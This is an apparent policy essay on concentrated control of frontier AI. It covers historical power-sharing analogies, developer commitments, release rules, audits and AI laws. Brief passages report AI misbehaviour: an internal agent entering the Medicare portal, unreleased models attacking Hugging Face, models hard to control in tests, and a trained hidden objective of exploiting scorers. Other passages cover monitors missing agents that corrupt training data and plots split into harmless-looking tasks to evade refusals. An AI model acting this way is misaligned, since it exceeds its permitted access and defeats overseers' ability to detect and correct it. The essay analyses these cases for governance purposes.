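*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) describes a case in which holders of power gave some of it up. In its model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution. When it does, the elite can offer to tax itself and give the money to the poor. But the poor know that the payments will stop when the threat passes. If threats are rare, the poor won't settle for a promise, so the elite gives them the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves instead of trusting the elite.

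The model implies that the elite can keep power if the poor are organised well enough to threaten revolution at any time, because everyone knows the elite will have to keep redistributing income to them. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state without full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

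Riots preceded Britain's electoral reform of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that he aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform increased the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. Another reform in 1867 increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and a third in 1884 doubled it. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, which fits the idea that voters used their new power to redistribute income.

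Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: elites came to believe in democracy, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform to strengthen its own position. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in the countries they study. Grey's speech is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because he had to persuade conservatives who would respond better to fear of revolution than to a case for democracy.

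For AI, the equivalent of extending the vote would be giving outsiders authority over the holder's later decisions, such as who can use future models. The British elite gave up that kind of authority because other people had the power to hurt them. In a simplified version of the model presented by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, an elite that faces no credible threat never extends the vote. If AI replaced the workers and soldiers a holder depends on, it would remove much of the threat that made reform attractive to earlier elites.

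### Nuclear weapons

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. In June 1946 it offered to give up that position. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new United Nations commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. Once an effective system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, which then numbered about nine.

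Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and negotiate about controls separately. Each government wanted the other to take the main risk first. The United States could still decide to keep its bombs after the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors and stopped its own programme, while the Soviet Union could secretly go on building a bomb after the United States had destroyed its stock. Disposal could not have made the two countries equal, because American scientists would still have known how to make new bombs.

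Baruch's plan did include a guarantor, the United Nations, which would punish violations, and no country could use its veto to protect itself. But the United States had far more allies there than the Soviet Union did, so the Soviets had little reason to regard the UN as neutral. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it went no further.

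The commitment problem may not be the whole explanation. Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb and might have wanted one whatever deal was offered. Historians also disagree about how seriously the United States, which tested two bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations, wanted a deal. Soviet scientists, helped by spies, eventually ended the monopoly without any agreement.

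South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without having to rely on another party to keep a promise. It had built six and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Technicians dismantled the weapons before the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to the public in 1993. International inspectors then examined the records and the remaining nuclear material and found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

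By then the weapons were worth much less to their owner. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the government wanted to escape its diplomatic isolation. In the worked example, a holder whose exclusive access was worth only 50 would share it without payment, because sharing would bring it 60. Some observers also suspect that the white minority government destroyed the bombs partly because it feared that a government led by the African National Congress would inherit them.

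South Africa's example is encouraging, but it applies only partly to AI. The country never had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and it destroyed its own instead of sharing them. Inspectors could also measure its uranium, whereas they would find it much harder to show that a developer had deleted every copy of a model.

A cautious holder might fear that others will break their promises once it has given up its advantage, as Russia did with Ukraine. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which it had never had full operational control over, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances that they would respect its borders. When Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, Ukraine had already handed over the warheads and had nothing left to withhold.

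### OpenAI's assist clause and profit cap

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

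OpenAI made this promise early, when nobody knew who would lead. The worked example suggests that developers should be most willing to make such a promise then. But no deposit or guarantor backs the clause, and OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough about safety. To invoke the clause for Anthropic, for example, OpenAI would have to declare a direct competitor both ahead and trustworthy, at great cost to its own investors.

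As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never invoked the clause, and its recent behaviour towards Anthropic, over the Pentagon contract and Navier–Stokes, looks like ordinary competition. None of this clearly breaks the promise, because OpenAI can say that the conditions haven't been met. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that OpenAI can interpret so freely.

The profit cap was more specific. In 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, created a company that could raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become extremely valuable, as the sole owner of AGI might.

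OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company, with a right to more if the share price rises far enough. Sam Altman had argued earlier that year that a cap made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. Competition would indeed limit any single company's profits, but removing the cap also removed the protection in case one company did come to dominate. OpenAI made the change when it needed much more money from investors.

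OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control over the company, but dropped that part of the plan after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and companies in those states. The public thus kept some legal protection where officials had the authority to insist on it, but no official has that authority over the assist clause.

### Leading in order to pull others along

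Anthropic's chief executive gives a reason for leading that combines fear of worse rivals with belief in the company's good intentions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it the "Race to the Top". He means showing that careful practices can succeed commercially, so that competitors feel pressure to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others up "with more force", though he accepts that the method also works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.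 He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Amodei writes, as evidence of good faith, that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Two decisions from 2026 fit this description. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for nine weeks, and it lost government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Both decisions probably cost it money, but neither required it to give up its best model. Withholding Mythos Preview may have protected Anthropic's technical lead by preventing distillation. The two decisions are therefore better evidence that the company will give up income than that it would give up exclusive access.

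Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that while Anthropic's example encourages competitors to adopt its safety practices, its progress also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefit doesn't justify the harm, especially since a company can set an example from second place. He also finds Anthropic's record mixed, because it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

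There is little evidence of how much influence a company gains by leading. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for the industry, soon advocated similar steps, as Amodei's theory predicts. But the government may have had its own reasons, and the timing can't show whether a company in second place would have had less effect.

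In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who writes about technology and politics, attacks the idea that the leading company should decide how fast the field moves. He is answering Amodei's September essay, which proposed that companies slow down together under outside monitoring. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and right about the dangers of commercial competition. But he objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way.

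Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to become like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. In his view, they will depend on the people they are judging if the AI industry's backers pay them well, and will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what its staff earn.

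METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports each side. METR worked unpaid, which removes the most direct form of dependence that Karpf describes, and its main finding reached the public despite Anthropic's redactions. But METR could not force Anthropic to act on that finding.

Karpf (2026) goes further in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter summary of his argument, saying that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That is too strong as a general claim, because a reputation for safety can attract staff and customers. But moral concerns and self-interest can conflict, probably most sharply when a company has the most to gain from moving faster. Karpf would instead make developers legally liable when their products break into websites, with penalties large enough that developers would slow down to protect themselves.

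By November Amodei was asking for legislation as well as voluntary restraint by companies, but Karpf's worry about who shapes the rules still applies, since a leading company that helps to write a law can favour requirements it already meets. Amodei also writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He may mean it, but Anthropic would decide when that point had come, and nobody outside the company could make it keep the promise.

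## Wider access or binding limits: what each remedy would do

A remedy can give more people access to the best AI, or leave access with the current holders and restrict what they may do. Anyone who favours wider access must first answer the case for keeping it narrow.

### The case for narrow access

The main reason to keep access narrow is misuse. Suppose one person in a million has the wish and the skill to turn a model into a weapon. A model with ten million users would have about ten such people, while a programme with 5,000 vetted users would almost certainly have none. Filters reduce the danger, but a determined user can keep rewording a request until it gets through, and a single success may be enough if the result is a deadly virus. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers would have a strong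 advantage over defenders.

Narrow access can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. In early December 2026, US agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects AI to keep gaining unforeseen abilities, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. But open-weight models have trailed the best public ones by only six to seven months in hacking, so a holder that withheld a hacking ability for two years would probably protect people for only part of that time.

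People also defend narrow access as a way to reduce racing. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down without being overtaken. But rivals who can't see how far ahead the leader is may assume the lead is large and speed up. OpenAI, for example, set its agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems because of a rumour.

The third reason is to allow more time for safety work. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Researchers can now study both behaviours directly.

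But that time comes from slower development, and a developer can withhold its models while racing to build better ones. News reports on Anthropic's announcement of 30 November disagree on whether it was slowing release or development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the next one, which matches other accounts of Amodei's essay. A pause in releases widens the internal-external gap, while a pause in training gives the public time to catch up.

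According to Mills, some insiders want to keep frontier models inside the leading companies and sell outsiders products built on them, for example in science and mathematics. The public would get some of the benefits with little risk of misuse, but the companies would decide which benefits to sell.

There is therefore a good case for narrow access on a few dangerous subjects, for limited periods. The case for withholding a model's help with law, economics or auditing is much weaker, and outsiders would need that help to check what the holder is doing.

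### Patel's release rule

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new model to improve future ones. Patel wants to add a condition: no model may help to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. The rule would apply to the whole industry. The main argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Building a successor is the most dangerous use of any model, because the successor can do everything the present model can do and more.
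2. The problems a developer must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model to build its successor.
3. A model that is too risky to release is therefore too risky to use for building its successor.

Patel supports the second premise with an example about monitors, the systems that read a model's reasoning and actions to catch dangerous behaviour. If a developer's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a swarm of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data.

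But the public and a developer's staff pose different risks. Suppose a filter misses one in a million harmful requests. If malicious users make ten million attempts, about ten will succeed, while none will succeed among the staff if nobody there tries. A model that did whatever it was asked might be safe with trusted researchers but disastrous if sold to the public. So the second premise is plausible for flaws in the model itself but doubtful for misuse by people.

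Patel's argument applies when a developer withholds a model because it distrusts the model itself, but not when it distrusts only the users. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April mainly because it feared that users would use it for hacking. By November, Mills's sources were describing unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to control even in internal tests, a situation that Patel's argument fits much better.

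The same report quotes Anthropic's statement that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company added that its responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". Events in 2026 support the statement. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the public models' safeguards, and unreleased models were also responsible for an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a model that is dangerous inside a company may be just as dangerous outside it. The statement therefore supports strict rules on internal use, including bans on using some models, more directly than it supports release.

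Patel allows developers two exceptions that make the rule safer but weaken it as a test. Developers could take time to build filters before a release, and the public version could refuse frontier AI research so that foreign competitors could not use it to speed up their own. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its research once Fable, the filtered version, had been on sale for 90 days. But if a model sabotages only AI research, a public version that refuses such work will never reveal the problem. AdamYedidia, who finds most of the essay convincing, also doubts that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe to build its successor.

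The second exception also leaves the most valuable ability exclusive, because the public would get the model's help with nearly everything except the research that lets a short lead grow into a large one. Even so, each new generation would become public before its developer could use it to build the next, so no developer could go through several generations in secret. Governments and competitors would have at least 90 days' notice.

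A law based on the proposal would have to close some gaps. Patel's rule restricts only the building of successors, so a developer could still use an unreleased model for hacking, political strategy or mathematics. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model still in training, which the rule would have allowed. A developer could also set a price that almost nobody could pay. At $10,000 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run would cost $1.3 billion instead of $6.5 million. The law would need to set a maximum price and a minimum supply of computing power.

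Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the motive for the rule but fears its incentives would be too perverse. For instance, a developer in a hurry to begin its next round of research would want to start the 90-day clock as soon as possible, even if its filters were not ready. An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to use their own newest models at once, and to distil the American ones during the wait.

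### Access for several independent bodies

A developer could give its best models to a few institutions that can check it and one another, rather than keep them secret or sell them to everyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent bodies access to strong AI so that no leader has it alone. Candidates include legislatures, courts, auditors and rival developers.

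Giving more bodies access to the model makes it more likely that somebody will discover abuse, but also that somebody will leak or misuse the model. Suppose each body works independently and has a 50% chance of discovering a holder's plot and a 2% chance per year of leaking the model.

| Bodies with access | Chance that at least one discovers the plot | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
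| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 18% |

With these numbers, going from one body to three adds far more protection than going from five to ten, while each added body raises the risk of a leak by almost the same amount. A few bodies might therefore be enough. But they would no longer be independent if they all relied on the holder's own model to analyse the evidence.

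Each kind of body that might be given access has a weakness. Legislators can summon witnesses and change the law, but a governing party might use the model against the opposition, so the opposition would need access too. Auditors have time and skill but usually can't force anyone to act. Rival developers have experts, chips and a commercial reason to expose misconduct. But they would also have a reason to copy what they saw, and access to a model that automates research could let them catch up at once.

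If a legislative committee runs its questions on the developer's servers, the developer can see what the committee suspects and can switch the service off. The committee would be safer with a copy of the model on public computers, although thieves would then have another place to steal the weights from. A law would protect the committee's access better than a contract, which the developer could decline to renew.

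Shared access mainly helps outsiders see and correct what the holder does. It leaves the developer's lead over the general public intact. The bodies selected to share access also gain power over everyone who was not selected, so they should include bodies that regularly oppose each other.

### A single national or international project

Some people would instead combine the leading developers in one project under government control. Forethought's 2024 essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares this with leaving several projects in competition. Centralisation would end the race between Western companies, but it might alarm China and intensify the race between countries. A government could help protect a single project from spies, though that project would also be a more attractive target. The essay considers the overall balance very unclear, but tentatively opposes centralisation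 because of the risk that it would concentrate power.

The argument about entrenchment supports the same warning. Merging Anthropic and OpenAI would lengthen the lead and remove the competitor best able to notice misconduct. The government would control the most capable AI, either alone or with the project's managers. Even a legislature that approved the project might later be unable to supervise it without comparable AI of its own.

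An international project would divide control among governments. In a 2025 Forethought report, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, MacAskill and Hadshar propose learning from Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites. They consider it a better model than the Manhattan Project, which was military, or the physics laboratory CERN, which is scientific, because AGI would have mainly commercial uses.

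Eleven countries signed the first Intelsat agreements in August 1964. Members invested in the system and voted in proportion to their shares. Comsat, a company created by the US Congress, began with 61% of the votes and managed the system. But important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points of votes beyond Comsat's own, about a third of what the other members held. Comsat could therefore block any decision but not make important ones alone. The first agreements were explicitly temporary. Permanent ones took effect in 1973 and stopped any member from casting more than 40% of the votes, whatever its share.

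The United States thus gave up some control over a technology it dominated. It did so in stages and kept a large share throughout, which eased the commitment problem. It also needed its partners, because a global telephone network requires ground stations and customers abroad. An AI leader depends on foreign partners too, especially for the machines that make advanced chips.

Satellites are a poor guide to AI in other ways. No member of Intelsat could have used its share of the system to overpower the rest, and nobody expected the satellites to design their own successors. The Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and set up its own network, Intersputnik, which posed little danger to anyone, but a second AI project outside the agreement could restart the race.

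Voting rules also don't determine who runs the machines. If a few managers had the only working access to the project's best model, they could mislead the governments meant to control them. An international project would need independent inspectors inside it for the same reason a company does.

### Limits that leave access exclusive

The table lists limits on a holder that keeps the best AI. For each one, it shows which part of the entrenchment argument the limit would affect and whether the holder could escape it.

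| Limit | What it acts on | Who enforces it | Could the holder remove it? | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained to refuse help with power grabs | The holder's ability to gain and entrench power | The developer | Yes, by retraining the model | Whoever writes the model's rules |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Outsiders' ability to see | The developer, unless a law requires audits | Yes, unless a law requires them | Auditors |
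| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders' ability to see | At Anthropic, the company itself | Yes, unless a law requires them | Evaluators |
| A waiting period before a model does AI research | How fast the lead grows | At Anthropic, the company itself | Yes, unless a law requires it | Competitors that do not wait |
| Official power to block a model | The lead itself and outsiders' ability to correct the holder | A public agency | Not lawfully | Government officials |
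| SB 53, California's law on frontier AI | Outsiders' ability to see | The state's attorney general | No, but Congress could override it | State officials |
| The European Union's code of practice | Outsiders' ability to see | The European Commission | It could leave the code but not the law behind it | The Commission |
| The White House Accord | Outsiders' ability to see | Nobody | Yes | Company boards and the auditors they hire |

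Most of these limits help outsiders to see what the holder is doing. Far fewer give anyone the power to stop it.

### Rules trained into the model

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, tells it to refuse to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. The version published in January 2026 applies this even to requests from Anthropic. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to consider whether power was gained by a fair process, whether it remains accountable, and whether the action is concealed. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, rules out uses such as mass surveillance, persecution and eroding people's participation in civic life.

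These rules address the danger that AI will replace people who might refuse orders. A model with such a rule could refuse to help with a plot that no outsider knew about. Because every copy would apply the same rule, an employee acting alone would find it hard to overcome.

Getting past a refusal would be much easier for the company. Anthropic's January constitution tells Claude not to resist legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down, because a model that resisted correction could be dangerous if its values were wrong. Anthropic's leaders could therefore have a refusal removed, as long as the staff or AI systems doing the work agreed. The constitution also covers only Claude models for general access. It acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, and the model most useful for a power grab might be one of those.

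A holder might also split a plot into tasks that each look harmless. No copy of the model would have enough information to refuse, unless a monitoring system compared the tasks. When a president and a court disagree about who has lawful authority, a model has to side with one of them or with neither. The Pentagon saw even Anthropic's narrower limits as a private company's veto over an elected government. Developers could reduce this problem by writing the rules in public and submitting changes to an outside body, though that body would then have some of the power the developers gave up.

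### Audits and embedded evaluators

An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty can compare how a model treats different people, search its training data, and examine its internal activity. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested such methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

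The model's hidden aim was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, which is very different from loyalty to a person. The experiment also had only four teams, too few to give a reliable success rate. Still, it suggests that auditors need much more than a customer's access. A developer would have to repeat the audit for every new model, because a disloyal model could follow a clean one.

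An auditor who visits occasionally also depends on the developer to disclose everything relevant. Anthropic's reports on its models' risks run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. As Amodei describes them, they would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

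Evaluators with an employee's access could discover an unreleased model or an unexplained jump in research speed months before the public did. But to prevent an abuse of power, they would need a wider remit. A team that checks safety practices might never ask which executives use the best model, how much computing power they get, or whether anyone reviews their requests. Evaluators would also need the right to publish their main findings without the company's approval. Without that right, they may discover more than they can tell the public, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report show.

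### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for laws built on five principles:

1. Developers assess a new frontier model's risks each time they begin to train it or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, test every frontier model.
3. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
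4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The principles cover models that the public can't use. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as sales, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. If officials could block only sales, each block would widen the gap between the developer and everyone else, as the Commerce Department's did in June.

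The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that an agency could lengthen. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has volunteered to try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

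*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports how much time the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

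The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and those in the first row generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027. A single six-week delay in training the next model, such as Anthropic's, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Developers can presumably keep improving their methods with older models during any of these delays.

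If every developer waits, the leader stays ahead but outsiders get more time to react. A developer that waits alone loses part of its lead to competitors, as Anthropic does in its two-week experiment, and one of them might use that time to gain exclusive access to the most capable AI instead. Lifland would prefer limits on the computing power developers devote to AI research, together with an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years safety work may need.

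Letting officials block a model would give them much more power than a waiting period would. Amodei's earlier proposal limited this blocking power to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It also called for protection against political favouritism. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature, but still prefers giving a government this power to letting companies judge their own activities.

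The four risks do not include the holder's own conduct. A company could pass every test with a well-behaved model and then use the model to gain political power. If officials could also block models to prevent this, they might use the same power against a company that supported their opponents. An independent court would need to be able to review each decision before the lead ended.

Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set only a minimum standard. He would let states go further in most areas, and would still let companies that obey the law be sued for harm they cause through carelessness. Several authorities could then act against a developer, so a president who controlled the federal agency could protect a favoured company from that agency but not from every state and court.

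### Laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

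The law's most relevant parts are the reports on internal use and the protection for employees, because both can reveal facts about a model that outsiders cannot test. But the law defines catastrophic risk through particular dangers, such as help with weapons and AI that escapes its developer's control. A model that faithfully helped executives gain political power might fall outside that definition. A million-dollar penalty would also matter little to a company that expected to dominate the world economy. Even if California learns of a danger through the law, the law does not let it forbid the model.

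The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law with sponsors from both parties, would extend this approach nationwide. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes it as a federal version of SB 53 and a similar New York law, including their reports on incidents and the risks of internal use.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to assess serious risks, protect its models from theft, report incidents, and usually admit outside evaluators. One risk it must assess is harmful manipulation, which is closer to the concerns about power than the risks on California's list. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act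 up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

European law may nevertheless miss the most important models. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before that point. It also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A developer that stopped selling its best models could escape much of the Act while increasing its lead over the public. A law on exclusive access would have to cover models based on what they can do, whether or not they are sold.

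### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

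The accord set no dates, but the companies later agreed on some with a government task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

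A company could therefore meet every December deadline before an auditor examined any of its models. The company would also choose its own auditor, so Karpf's comparison with Enron's accountants applies even more directly here than to METR, which Anthropic did not pay. Still, an auditor could make concealment harder, especially if several companies' auditors used the same standards and published their results.

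Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Binding rules would solve part of the enforcement problem, but they would give more power to an administration that also wants to use the technology. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might reasonably doubt that such a body would judge its safety practices impartially.

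### Limits on a government that holds the best AI

SB 53, the European code and the accord all regulate companies, and would do little to restrain a government that had taken over the best model. Amodei argues that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with full control of AI, and that both need checks. For companies, he suggests structures such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. For governments, he suggests several new laws.

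One law would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation instead of blindly obeying commanders. A court or legal panel might have an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise lawful authority. Another would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons within the country. A third would stop agencies from buying bulk data about citizens that companies have collected, because AI could infer intimate details from it. These laws would restore some of the restraint that human soldiers and officials have provided by refusing orders.

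Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the government may use in that case. This would widen access where people could lose their liberty or their business because the government's AI was more capable than theirs. The right would have to cover computing power as well as models, because a tax office running 10,000 agents against a small company's one would have a large advantage even if all of them were copies of the same model.

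Courts would have to enforce all of these limits, and could do so only while officials still obeyed the courts. A legislature would therefore need to pass such laws before a government came to rely on AI that obeyed only its leaders.
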